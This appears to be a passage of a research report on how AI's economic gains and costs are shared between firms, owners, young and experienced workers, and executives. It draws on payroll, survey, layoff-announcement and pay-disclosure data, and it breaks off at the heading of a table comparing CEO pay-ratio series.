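Highfill and Samuels, of the Bureau of Economic Analysis, used the agency's industry accounts to study AI. They ranked broad sectors by the share of firms that used AI, and compared the top quarter with the rest before and after the end of 2021. Sectors that used AI heavily, such as information and professional services, had faster productivity growth afterwards and used fewer inputs per unit of output. Their workforces also shifted toward younger and less educated people.

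When Highfill and Samuels chose a different starting date for AI, most of these results weakened, and they found a new one, that AI saves labor. The sample is small, because the top quarter contains only about five sectors and the period afterwards lasts just two years, when the economy was still recovering from the pandemic. Highfill and Samuels also examined 38 outcomes, so about two would pass the usual test of statistical significance by luck even if AI had no effect.

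A third study, *AI Utilization and Economic Performance* by Makridis, Highfill and Samuels, connects the two approaches. It replaces estimated exposure with workers' own reports of how often they used AI in 2025 and early 2026. Where an industry's workers in a given state used AI more, its output there had grown faster since 2020. The differences in employment were also positive but imprecise. The output pattern did not appear when the researchers used only businesses' reports, industry by industry. They rightly call the results descriptive, because they measured AI use after the growth it might explain. Successful firms may have had more money to spend on AI.

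The agency's work on prices is more relevant to who gained. *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (Highfill and Samuels 2026) reports that purchasers pay lower prices in industries that use AI intensively. Part of the difference is related to lower costs, particularly for labor and materials. The lower prices fit ITIF's argument about competition, and the 29-cent calculation does not include this gain. However, the link between AI use and prices is only an association, and lower labor costs per unit sold may mean that workers produce more, that firms employ fewer of them, or both.

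### What executives report

Another way to isolate AI's effect is to ask the people who see a company's accounts. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 financial executives around the end of 2025 for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. They asked the executives how much AI had changed their company's revenue, staff numbers and costs over the past year, and what change they expected in 2026. The table gives the average answers. Large firms are those with at least 500 employees.

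| Change due to AI | Large firms, 2025 | Small firms, 2025 | Large firms, 2026 (expected) | Small firms, 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | +1.0% | +0.5% | +1.8% | +1.8% |
| Employees | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.7% | +0.1% |
| Labor cost per worker | 0.0% | −0.1% | −0.3% | −0.4% |

According to these answers, employees as a group received almost none of the extra revenue in 2025. For 2026, executives at large firms expected AI to raise revenue by 1.8 percent while their firms spent about 1 percent less on staff. Owners did not necessarily get the difference, because revenue also has to pay for materials and the AI itself.

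The survey supports Johnston and Makridis on the direction of the split, but the sizes of the effects are hard to reconcile. If AI had raised output in exposed industries by 10 percent by 2024, executives should have noticed more than a 1 percent effect on revenue in 2025. Even in finance, where the gains were among the largest, AI raised revenue per employee by only about 0.8 percent. Differences in scope explain only part of the gap, since the survey covers one year and the average firm, whereas the 10 percent built up over several years and compares industries a standard deviation apart in exposure.

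Executives may be wrong about their own companies. They chose from ranges such as "1 to 5 percent", which the researchers converted to midpoints, and they cannot observe how the year would have gone without AI. When asked directly about output per worker, they put AI's contribution in 2025 at 1.8 percent, three times the 0.6 percent implied by their answers on revenue and staff. Baslandze and colleagues think the extra revenue will come later, noting that the 1.8 percent matches the gain implied by executives' revenue and staff forecasts for 2026. Alternatively, AI may save time without increasing sales. Executives at the median firm reported no productivity gain in 2025.

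The revenue gains were most closely related to new products and to reaching customers more effectively, and had no clear relation to cutting labor costs. That is good for workers at those firms, but some of the new customers may have come from rivals, whose workers then lose out, as happened when French manufacturers bought robots. Stated motives are also a doubtful guide to what follows. TechInformed, a trade publication, reports that a July 2026 paper from the Bureau of Economic Analysis found that early adopters' reasons for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries.

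Across the whole economy, the executives' forecasts for 2026 amount to about 500,000 fewer jobs because of AI, or less than 0.4 percent of employment. Finance accounts for more than a fifth of the expected loss, although it employs a much smaller share of the workforce. Half the executives wrote that AI would replace no roles at their company. Those who expected replacement mostly mentioned clerical work such as bookkeeping and data entry. Overall, the executives expected the share of their staff in routine clerical jobs to fall by more than 2 percentage points by 2028.

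### AI before the chatbots

Companies used AI to forecast sales and detect fraud long before generative AI was available. Tania Babina and colleagues studied American firms in that earlier period and found that AI investment led to new products and to higher sales, employment and market value. Their study was published in 2024. The firms that bought robots in Spain also grew and added workers.

The effects on workers inside the firms were less even. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues) used online résumés to identify what each company's AI developers were building, and matched those projects to descriptions of other people's work. For example, if a bank's developers built models of credit risk, its credit analysts became more exposed to AI. Companies needed less labor for exposed tasks, and employment within firms shifted away from highly paid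 occupations. Yet those occupations' share of employment rose in the economy as a whole, because the firms adopting AI employed more of these workers and grew faster. Adopters were already larger and paid more, so their growth may not be entirely due to AI.

Minniti, Prettner and Venturini (2025), in *AI innovation and the labor share in European regions*, used AI patents since 2000 to measure AI's effect on labor's share of income across whole regions, which studies of growing firms do not show. The sample covers 238 regions in 21 countries (Minniti, Prettner and colleagues, 2026, *AI and the Distribution of Income Between Capital and Labour*). Each doubling of a region's AI patenting lowered labor's share by 0.5 to 1.6 percent, or 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points from an average share of 52 percent. The overall reduction they attribute to AI is smaller, at 0.09 to 0.31 percentage points.

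People with high and medium education lost the most, mainly through lower wages. For less educated workers, a small rise in employment offset part of the loss. In a follow-up, Minniti, Prettner and Venturini (2026) estimate that AI reduced what employers spent on highly skilled workers relative to low-skilled ones by nearly 7 percent. Johnston and Makridis found the opposite in the United States, where graduates got the largest raises.

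The studies may disagree because they measure different things. Patents show where people invent AI, but a region's inventions may be used mostly elsewhere. The European data also predate generative AI. The European result is useful mainly because it finds a lower labor share on another continent, with different labor laws and an earlier kind of AI. The measured reduction was small, at most a third of a point.

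### Profits along the supply chain

In Baslandze and colleagues' survey, the median small firm expected to spend $12,500 on AI in 2026, and the median large firm $300,000. Most of this spending goes to subscriptions, services and training. Ordinary companies rent AI, while a handful of technology companies buy the chips and build the data centers, so the owners of the two groups have had very different results.

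Nvidia's shareholders have gained the most. The chipmaker made a profit of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in a single quarter, or 56 cents per dollar of sales, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Data centers provided about 93 percent of the revenue. Such a high margin fits the prediction that profits go to suppliers with few rivals.

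Much of Nvidia's revenue is money from other technology companies' shareholders. Fortune reported in October that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned as much as $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from about $410 billion the year before. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Alphabet and Meta were spending more cash than their businesses brought in.

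The profits reported by companies that buy AI servers do not yet reflect the servers' full cost. If a company pays $100 billion for servers that last five years, it records an expense of about $20 billion a year, while Nvidia records the whole sale immediately. Total corporate profits therefore rise as soon as the servers arrive, before anyone has used them to produce anything. An investor who owns all of these companies has gained much less than Nvidia's results suggest, unless customers eventually pay enough for AI to cover the servers.

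OpenAI, the best-known AI developer, does not yet earn enough from its customers to cover its costs, so its investors are paying for part of what those customers use. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) that the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion.

The profits of companies that buy AI have hardly changed. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 percent of companies reported some effect of AI on operating profit, no more than in the previous survey. This agrees with the executives' reports of no productivity gain at the typical firm in 2025. Owners of companies that sell scarce parts of the AI supply chain have clearly earned large profits, but there is little sign yet that owners of companies that use AI have.

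### Bonuses at the Korean chipmakers

SK Hynix, a South Korean company, is the leading supplier of the fast memory chips that Nvidia's processors need, and its profits have soared with demand for AI. Its unions bargained for a fixed share of those profits, and in September 2025 the company agreed to put 10 percent of its yearly operating profit into bonuses and to abolish the limit on what each employee could receive. Employees get 80 percent of each year's bonus at once and the rest over the following two years.

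SK Hynix's agreement gives employees a tenth of operating profit, which was about 47 trillion won in 2025. Divided among some 34,000 employees, that tenth is roughly 140 million won each, or nearly $100,000. Employees receive about 10 cents of each additional dollar of profit, less than the roughly 30 cents that American firms shared after winning a valuable patent, although the patent figure includes ordinary raises. The agreement gives nothing to people who work for SK Hynix's suppliers.

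The deal led to a dispute at SK Hynix's larger rival, Samsung Electronics, which limited bonuses to half of annual salary and based them on a measure of profit that employees could not check. Samsung's unions demanded a formula tied to operating profit and an end to the limit, and the dispute continued into 2026. For 2025, staff in Samsung's chip division received bonuses of 47 percent of salary, while those at SK Hynix received about 148 percent. SK Hynix had earned far more per employee, so bargaining explains only part of the difference. But under the limit SK Hynix had abolished, its employees would have received at most about a third as much.

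## Payroll records and surveys on what AI has cost workers

AI could eliminate workers' jobs, close off entry-level positions, hold down pay, or make work harder and more closely monitored. These harms appear in different records. Payroll data show a layoff as a departure, but they show no departure when an employer decides not to hire a graduate, who may never learn that AI was the reason. Totals can also hide losses. The financial executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues reported that AI had not changed staff numbers in 2025, but a firm's headcount would also stay the same if it replaced its trainees with experienced workers.

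### Young workers in ADP's payroll records

The best-known evidence of harm comes from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million workers at American firms. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), an August 2026 update of a 2025 Stanford study, follows one set of ADP's client firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees under 70.

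The researchers ranked occupations by AI exposure and divided them into five groups. Software development and customer service are highly exposed, while cleaning and manual labor are among the least exposed. Within each age group, the researchers then compared the two most exposed groups with the other three.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the more exposed occupations fell by about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the less exposed ones grew by about 10 percent. If employment in the more exposed occupations had also grown by 10 percent, they would have had 110 young workers in June 2026 for every 100 in November 2022. They had 89, or 19 percent fewer, which is the study's headline figure. This figure measures the gap between the two groups of occupations, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. Total employment of people aged 22 to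 25 fell by only about 2 percent, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the decline.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the more exposed occupations rose by about 10 percent. This is the study's most useful comparison, because a general slump in software or customer service should have hurt 45-year-olds too. Across all ages, employment at these firms grew by 6 percent overall and by 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so Brynjolfsson and his colleagues see no sign of widespread job losses.

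The gap for young workers has grown. By the same measure, it was 15 percent in July 2025. It comes from firms hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs after 2022, since those already in such jobs became less likely to leave or lose them. The people harmed were therefore mostly those who would have been hired, and layoff counts don't include them.

The researchers tested whether the type of AI use matters, using Anthropic's data on what people ask its AI model Claude to do. The data separate requests to do a task outright from requests for help with it. Where an occupation's automation score was one standard deviation higher, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for workers aged 22 to 25, 4 points lower for those aged 26 to 30, and less than 1 point lower for those over 40. Where people mostly used AI for help, young workers' employment did not fall, and employment of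 workers aged 41 to 49 rose slightly. One possible reason for the larger gap among young workers is that AI is better at what people learn from textbooks than at what they learn on the job, and recent graduates have mostly textbook knowledge.

Pay hardly differed between jobs more and less exposed to AI. Young new hires' starting salaries had no clear relation to exposure. Among workers of every age who stayed with their employer, real base pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs. The records cover only base salary, so they leave out the bonuses and shares that make up much of the pay in the best-paid exposed occupations.

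### Interest rates, overhiring and taxes

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that young workers' employment grew 17.9 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. Higher interest rates also reduce hiring, by making borrowing more expensive, and the Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Adjusting for occupations' sensitivity to interest rates changes the gap to 17.8 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that exposed occupations are, if anything, less sensitive to rates than others, since construction is very sensitive and has little exposure to AI.

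That adjustment may miss how higher interest rates affected software companies that depend on investors' money, because its measure of sensitivity comes from the years before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods. The timing is stronger evidence against interest rates as the explanation, since the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked and while they were falling.

The gap barely changes when the researchers leave out computer occupations, and is only slightly smaller without technology firms, so it also doesn't seem to come mainly from technology companies correcting their overhiring during the pandemic. Relative to the least exposed jobs, young people's employment in the most exposed ones rose 13 points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020, and was back at that level by November 2022. A correction should have stopped there, but relative employment fell by another 17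 points.

This rules out the simplest version of the overhiring explanation, but a slower version could still explain part of the decline. Someone hired at 23 in 2021 was 28 in 2026 and probably still in that job, because fewer people have been quitting or losing their jobs. An employer with plenty of 28-year-olds has fewer openings for 23-year-olds. However, the researchers find a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree, which counts against this explanation because people start those jobs at a wider range of ages.

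A change in tax law could also explain the gap. From 2022, American companies could no longer deduct the cost of research, including software development, in the year they spent the money, which made programmers more expensive to employ. The researchers again point out that the gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer jobs. Congress restored the immediate deduction for research done in the United States in July 2025, and the gap has grown since then, which also counts against this explanation.

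Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Exposed jobs employ more graduates, and adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the 18-point gap to 9 points. In a second sample, the adjustment cuts a 19-point gap to 6, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The payroll data can't show whether these smaller figures are closer to AI's effect. They are if graduates have been doing worse for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. But if AI replaces the knowledge that degrees provide, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

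It is also unclear how far the result applies outside ADP's clients, which are larger than the average firm. The American Community Survey, a large yearly survey by the Census Bureau, shows a gap of only 2.2 points between 2022 and 2024, with a margin of error that includes zero, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP data. The gaps in the two sources are similar in professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. They differ mainly in education, health and public administration, where young people's employment in exposed jobs did much better in the national survey. Some young people who would once have joined a bank may now be doing office work at a hospital or a school, which would be a smaller loss than having no job. The Census Bureau also changed its population estimates in 2024, which makes the survey's totals less reliable for this purpose.

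Brynjolfsson and his colleagues describe their findings as early indicators rather than proof that AI caused the decline. The decline is well supported for office jobs in business services. AI is a good candidate for the cause because the decline varies by workers' age and by how AI is used, but it could account for anywhere from a small part of the gap to most of it.

### Chatbots and pay in Denmark

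Danish data show which firms and employees use AI, unlike payroll records from ADP. In late 2023 and late 2024, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed people in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers. Each round drew about 25,000 responses, and the 2024 round covered 7,000 workplaces. The economists linked the answers to official records of every respondent's monthly earnings and hours.

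*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) compares how Danish workers' earnings and hours changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. By the end of 2024, they had changed no differently for people who used chatbots at work than for people who did not, and the data rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent in either direction. The result was the same for people who used chatbots daily and for people who said they saved more than an hour a day. Users did earn more than similar colleagues who did not use chatbots, by 9 percent if their employer encouraged it and 4 percent otherwise, but the gap was just as large before ChatGPT existed because people who were already doing well were more likely to try it.

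An earlier version of the study calculated how much of the benefit reached workers. In Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, users reported saving 2.8 percent of their working hours on average, about an hour in a 37-hour week. Only 3 to 7 percent of that productivity gain reached their pay:

rise in pay = 2.8% × (3% to 7%) = 0.08% to 0.2%

Someone earning $50,000 a year would get between $40 and $100 more. This share, 3 to 7 cents per dollar, is far below the 30 cents that Kline and colleagues found American companies sharing with workers after a valuable patent. Employers did not necessarily keep the other 93 to 97 percent as profit, because an hour saved benefits a firm only if the employee uses it productively, and workers may overestimate how much time they save.

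Rigid pay scales do not explain the result. Danish teachers' pay depends on collective agreements, while software developers and marketing staff negotiate their own, yet none of these groups saw a detectable change in pay. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that some people may accept unchanged pay because AI makes their work easier or more interesting. Among users, 97.7 percent said that chatbots had not affected their earnings.

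### How both findings can hold

The American and Danish studies may seem to contradict each other, but they measure different things.

| | ADP study | Danish study |
|---|---|---|
| Who is compared | More and less exposed occupations | Users and nonusers of AI in the same occupation |
| Main finding | Fewer jobs for people aged 22 to 25 | No effect on earnings or hours above 2% |
| Effect on pay | Little difference in base pay | None detected |
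| End of data | June 2026 | December 2024 |

The studies' findings agree on pay and on experienced workers, who have kept their jobs in both countries. The Danish survey sampled only people already working in exposed occupations. If AI mainly hurts people trying to enter those occupations, comparing workers who use it with those who do not would miss the harm.

Humlum and Vestergaard checked for this using the records of everyone employed at the surveyed workplaces. Early-career employment had fallen in several exposed occupations in Denmark too, including software development and customer support, but it had fallen just as much at workplaces that did not encourage chatbots. Across the exposed occupations, the share of early-career workers dropped by about 0.6 percentage points, from roughly 8 percent. About 43 percent of workplaces encouraged chatbots, and the data rule out that this lowered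 the share at those workplaces by more than a third of a point. Encouragement can therefore explain at most 0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 points, or less than a quarter of the drop.

This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the decline in junior jobs, at least up to the end of 2024, but it is not conclusive. A firm that expects AI to do junior work next year may stop hiring before it has bought anything, and it would still be in the comparison group. Firms without AI may also hire less because they lose business to firms that have it. Humlum and Vestergaard think such effects are small, because the 11 occupations kept a steady 20 percent of all hours worked in Denmark. But that share could hold steady even if work shifted from young to older workers.

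The Danish and American data also cover different periods. Most chatbots in 2024 answered questions and drafted text, while by 2026 firms could give whole projects to AI agents. The American gap grew by several points after the Danish data end. Danish data through 2026 would be a much better test than further argument about the existing figures. ADP's records cannot provide that test, because ADP anonymizes its clients and researchers cannot find out which of them use AI. The Stanford group compared states instead. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs fell furthest, by about 19 percent, in states where people use Claude most. Those states may also have more technology companies, so the comparison is only suggestive.

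### Hiring and unemployment in other data

Other American data mostly show the same pattern as ADP's, but the size of the effect is less certain. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses two public sources, the monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate and Census records of hiring. It compares young and older workers in exposed jobs with those in other jobs. Young people's employment was relatively weaker in exposed jobs, but how much weaker depended on what the study measured. A relative decline can occur even while the number of young people in exposed jobs is growing.

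Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini Maasoum found slower junior hiring at American firms that had adopted AI, the opposite of the Danish result. They identified adopters from job advertisements that mention generative AI skills. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that such advertisements show who actually uses chatbots, since ordinary employees need no special skills to use one. But firms that advertise for AI specialists may be the ones building software to replace junior work. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler propose instead that remote work has slowed junior hiring by making firms less willing to train beginners. In their data, accounting for remote work removes much of the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as closely as they could with ADP's records, the link remained.

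Researchers at the California Policy Lab studied claims for unemployment benefits and found suggestive signs that college-educated Californians in jobs exposed to AI were being laid off at higher rates. California has an unusual concentration of AI companies and their customers, so the same pattern may appear elsewhere later, or it may be limited to the state.

None of this has raised national unemployment. The rate fell to 4 percent in November 2026, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, although forecasters had expected them to add 90,000. One weak month is poor evidence of a trend, but the combination shows why the unemployment rate is a bad measure of whether entry-level jobs are disappearing. It counts only people who are looking for work and have none, so a graduate who takes a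 café job or returns to university does not raise it.

### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

News reports most often cite figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off employees find new jobs. It counts the job cuts that American employers announce and records the reasons they give. Employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, 21 percent of all announced cuts, according to a Chinese report, 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). In all of 2025, they attributed 54,836 to AI, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026).

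These numbers amount to about 13,000 cuts a month, which is small compared with the more than 1.5 million people American employers typically lay off or dismiss each month for all reasons. The number of cuts also varies greatly from month to month.

| Month in 2026 | Cuts attributed to AI | Share of announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| April | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 38,579 | 40% |
| June | 14,029 | 31% |
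| July | about 11,000 | 33% |
| October | about 1,300 | 3% |
| November | 20,992 | 28% |

The May figure was the highest since Challenger began tracking AI as a reason for job cuts in 2023, according to Fox Business' *AI remains top reason for US job cuts for third straight month*. The drop by October and the rise in November reflect which large companies happened to announce cuts, not a change in AI's effect on workers. In November, the consumer products maker Procter & Gamble said it would cut 20 to 30 percent of its product-supply workforce by 2030. That month consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts, and employers in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, announced 15,790, according to Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*. If most of these cuts belong to that plan, it accounts for most of November's AI total, and many of the jobs will exist for years yet. CME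 Group (2026), which runs financial exchanges, warns that the count does not separate immediate cuts from later ones.

Employers may exaggerate AI's role, because blaming AI makes a chief executive look modern and avoids admitting to falling sales or overhiring, and nobody checks the stated reason. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor-market data firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that workers were not being replaced en masse in the data she sees. AI can also lead to layoffs without doing the work of the people laid off. CME Group reported that Andy Challenger, an executive at Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said of April's cuts that the money for these roles was going to AI whether or not AI was replacing the jobs. A company that fires marketing staff to pay for a data center may honestly name AI as the reason, but its layoffs don't show whether software can do marketing.

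The count can also be too low. It misses firms that shrink by not replacing people who leave, and freelancers who lose clients. Some employers prefer vaguer words such as "restructuring", because customers and remaining staff dislike hearing that machines are replacing people. If the ADP study is right that the damage comes through reduced hiring, most of it would never appear in a layoff announcement. The count is therefore better evidence of what companies want to say about AI than of how many jobs AI has ended.

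Employers announced 692,510 job cuts of all kinds in the first eleven months of 2026, 41 percent fewer than in the same period of 2025. Much of that drop came from the federal government, which had made very large cuts the year before. Blumenfeld reports that government cuts fell by 92 percent, to 23,794, which implies almost 300,000 a year earlier. Without government, the decline is still more than a fifth. Technology cuts, however, rose by 16 percent, to 178,450. November's AI cuts came largely from other industries. According to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), Challenger said that consumer products makers and insurers were now tying AI to long-term plans for how they work. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts that month, their most on record.

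### What a lost job costs

Laid-off workers usually lose far more than the pay they miss while unemployed. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan, tracked long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs at struggling firms. Six years later, these workers still earned about 25 percent less than they would have otherwise. Most had found new jobs, but at lower pay, because they had lost the seniority, and often the specialized skills, that made them valuable to their old employer.

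Laid-off workers lose less in earnings when jobs are plentiful. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, studied American men with at least three years at their firm who lost their jobs in mass layoffs. Over their later careers, they lost 1.4 years of their former earnings if national unemployment was below 6 percent at the time, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent. With unemployment at 4 percent, the smaller figure is more relevant, and it comes to $84,000 for someone who earned $60,000 a year. The Dutch workers whose employers automated lost much less on average, 9 percent of a year's earnings, because most of them kept their jobs.

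Nobody can yet make the same calculation for people who lost their jobs to AI. Employers have attributed large numbers of layoffs to it only since 2025, so six years of earnings data on those workers won't be available before 2031. Payroll and tax records also don't show why a person left a job. Researchers would need to link those records to evidence of how each employer used AI, and compare the people who lost their jobs with similar people who did not.

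The older estimates of workers' losses could be too low or too high for AI. While a machinist whose factory closes can look for work at another, a translator whose employer switches to AI will find that other employers have the same software, which would make the losses larger. But many exposed workers have degrees and general skills, which should help them change occupation and so reduce their losses.

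Studies of people who graduated from university in a recession are a closer comparison for young people who fail to get a first job. Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz (2012) found in Canadian records that a typical recession reduced new graduates' earnings by about 9 percent at first. The loss halved within five years and disappeared after ten. These graduates recovered mainly by moving to better employers once hiring picked up. If AI has permanently removed some junior posts, the people who wanted them may not make the same recovery.

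### Workload and monitoring

AI may give people who keep their jobs more to do. In the Danish survey, 12 percent of chatbot users whose employers had done nothing to promote the technology reported extra work because of it. Where employers did promote it, about 17 percent of users had taken on new kinds of tasks. More than a third of the new AI-related work was checking AI's output or making sure that its use followed the rules. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10 percent also reported extra work, mostly from dealing with pupils who had.

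Among users, 85 percent said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and fewer than 10 percent took more breaks. Recorded hours did not change, so Danish workers were apparently doing more in the same day for the same pay. Whether that leaves them worse off depends on the tasks. They may be happier if they swap form-filling for conversations with clients, but perhaps not if they swap writing for correcting a machine's mistakes.

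For *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026), Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye observed an American technology company with about 200 employees for eight months and interviewed more than 40 of them. The company offered AI tools but did not require anyone to use them. Employees worked faster, took on tasks that had belonged to other people, and let work spread into lunch breaks and evenings. They did much of this by choice, because AI made it easy to start something new. The study covers only one enthusiastic technology company, so it can't show how common this pattern is. Official statistics on hours would probably miss the extra work, since salaried staff seldom record brief tasks done outside normal hours.

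Most of the good evidence on monitoring is older than generative AI. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes*, by Daniel Ravid and colleagues, combined 94 samples totaling 23,461 people. It found that electronic monitoring increased stress, and found no evidence that it improved performance. AI allows more monitoring, because software can read messages and listen to calls that no manager would have time for. Andy Challenger told *Human Resources Director* that employers could use email and Slack data to see whether staff were losing interest in their jobs, though he thought short surveys were more reliable. Some employers also track how much their staff use AI, and workers at Amazon began gaming an internal leaderboard that did this.

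Workers in the largest international survey on the subject were more positive about AI than about monitoring. Marguerita Lane, Morgan Williams and Stijn Broecke (2023) surveyed 5,334 workers in finance and manufacturing in seven countries for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). About four in five users of AI said it had improved their performance, and three in five said they enjoyed their work more. But where the AI collected data on workers, more than half of users felt more pressure to perform. The survey took place in early 2022, so it covers older kinds of AI, and it missed people who had already lost their jobs to AI.

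### Easier work and better jobs

The customer-support study that found a 15 percent rise in productivity covered 5,172 agents. When an AI assistant suggested replies, customers were more polite and asked for a manager less often. This is an improvement in the agents' work that wage statistics don't measure. In Denmark, between 64 and 90 percent of chatbot users in each occupation said the chatbots saved them time, though they were more divided about whether the chatbots made their jobs more satisfying.

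AI may also help people get into better-paid occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbot users changed occupation more often than nonusers after November 2022, although the two groups had done so at similar rates before. Users moved most often into IT support and office work, where nobody needs a license and newcomers can choose their own tools. Humlum and Vestergaard found no such effect for teachers or accountants, who need years of formal training. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes.

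Most of that 12-point gain probably isn't due to AI. People generally change occupation because the new one pays better, so a fairer comparison would be with people who switched without using a chatbot. Only about 3 of the 12 points came from moving to occupations with higher typical pay. The switchers were also too few to raise chatbot users' average earnings. Still, the finding fits the experiments in which AI helped beginners most. It also complicates the evidence from the American payroll records, because AI that lets an employer manage with fewer juniors may also let a shop assistant do an IT support job that once required more experience.

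## Executive pay disclosures and the CEO-to-worker pay ratio

ADP's payroll records count only base salary, which is a small part of a CEO's pay. At the 350 largest American companies, salary made up about 6 percent of average CEO pay in 2024, while shares and options made up 79 percent, according to the Economic Policy Institute. Evidence on executive pay therefore comes mainly from the disclosures that companies file for their shareholders.

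The number people most often take from these filings is the CEO-to-worker pay ratio, a chief executive's yearly pay divided by a typical worker's. Published ratios for 2025 range from 99-to-1 to 614-to-1, even without Elon Musk, whose Tesla pay distorts any average that includes it. This range comes almost entirely from differences in method.

### What companies have to disclose

The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, requires large listed American companies to publish their CEO-to-worker pay ratio every year, and the first ratios appeared in 2018. Each company finds its median employee, who earns more than half the workforce and less than the other half, and divides the CEO's pay by that employee's pay. *Executive Excess* (Anderson, 2026), a yearly report from the left-leaning Institute for Policy Studies, describes how the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates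 American stock markets, defines the two pay figures.

The CEO's pay includes salary, bonus, perks, any rise in the value of a pension, and the estimated value of shares and options on the day the board grants them. Companies identify the median employee from their worldwide workforce, including part-time and temporary staff. They may not convert part-time pay to its full-time equivalent, and they may leave out foreign staff only if those make up 5 percent or less of the total. They do not count subcontractors' employees.

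A store chain that relies on part-timers will report a higher pay ratio than one that pays the same hourly wage to full-timers. A company can lower its ratio by outsourcing its cleaners.

The widest pay gap in Anderson's report is at Lumentum, which is profiting from AI by making components for AI data centers. It has some 10,500 employees in China, Thailand and other countries. Its CEO received $27.7 million, or 2,884 times the median employee's $9,595. The median has fallen since 2019 because hourly factory workers have become a larger share of the staff. Hiring more of them could increase the ratio even if every employee got a raise. The ratio partly reflects where Lumentum makes its products, and it is almost no evidence of how AI has affected American pay.

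### Granted and realized pay

Most of a CEO's pay is shares that the CEO cannot sell for several years, so its value depends on when it is measured. Granted pay counts the shares at their value when the board awards them. Realized pay counts them at their value when they vest (become the executive's property), and counts options at their value when the executive exercises them.

Suppose a CEO gets $2 million in salary and bonus. The board also grants the CEO 100,000 new shares, worth $100 each at the time, which will vest in three years. In the year of the grant, 200,000 shares from an older award vest. The company's typical worker earns $80,000.

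| | Granted pay | Realized pay |
|---|---|---|
| Salary and bonus | $2 million | $2 million |
| New award, 100,000 shares at $100 | $10 million | not counted yet |
| Old award, 200,000 shares at $100 | counted three years ago | $20 million |
| Total | $12 million | $22 million |
| Ratio to a worker's pay | 150-to-1 | 275-to-1 |

If the share price was $40 when the board made the old award, granted pay for the year of that award included $8 million. The other $12 million comes from the later rise in the share price and never appears in granted pay. Realized pay can also be lower than granted pay. If the price had fallen to $20 and the board had still granted $10 million of new shares, realized pay would be $6 million and the ratio would be 75-to-1, half the ratio based on granted pay.

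Realized pay better measures what executives have gained from a rising stock market. Granted pay is better for judging boards, because it is closer to what they meant to give. Neither shows what a CEO earned in a particular year. For example, a spokesperson told Fortune (2022) that Amazon had to report an award to its chief executive, Andy Jassy, as pay for 2021, although it vests over ten years.

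### The main series compared

The Economic Policy Institute (EPI) publishes both kinds of ratio, going back to 1965. It says it cannot measure what a particular firm pays its American workers, so it uses the average wages and benefits of full-time production and nonsupervisory workers in the same industries, about $84,000 in 2024. Its realized ratio was 21-to-1 in 1965 and 281-to-1 in 2024. EPI's *CEO pay surged in 2025* reports a ratio of 325-to-1 for 2025.

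The AFL-CIO averages the ratios that S&P 500 companies disclose, though it notes that not all companies calculate them the same way. Anderson uses the same filings but selects the 100 S&P 500 companies with the lowest median pay. The data firm Equilar reports medians instead of averages, for 500 companies in Chen and Yu (2026), in *CEO Pay Trends*, and for 100 large companies in figures that Fair Play Talks reports. Another data firm, C-Suite Comp, produces the broadest series, which appears in The Executive Brief's *CEO pay gap hits 99-to-1 in 2025*.

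| Series | Companies | CEO pay | Typical worker | Ratio, 2025 |
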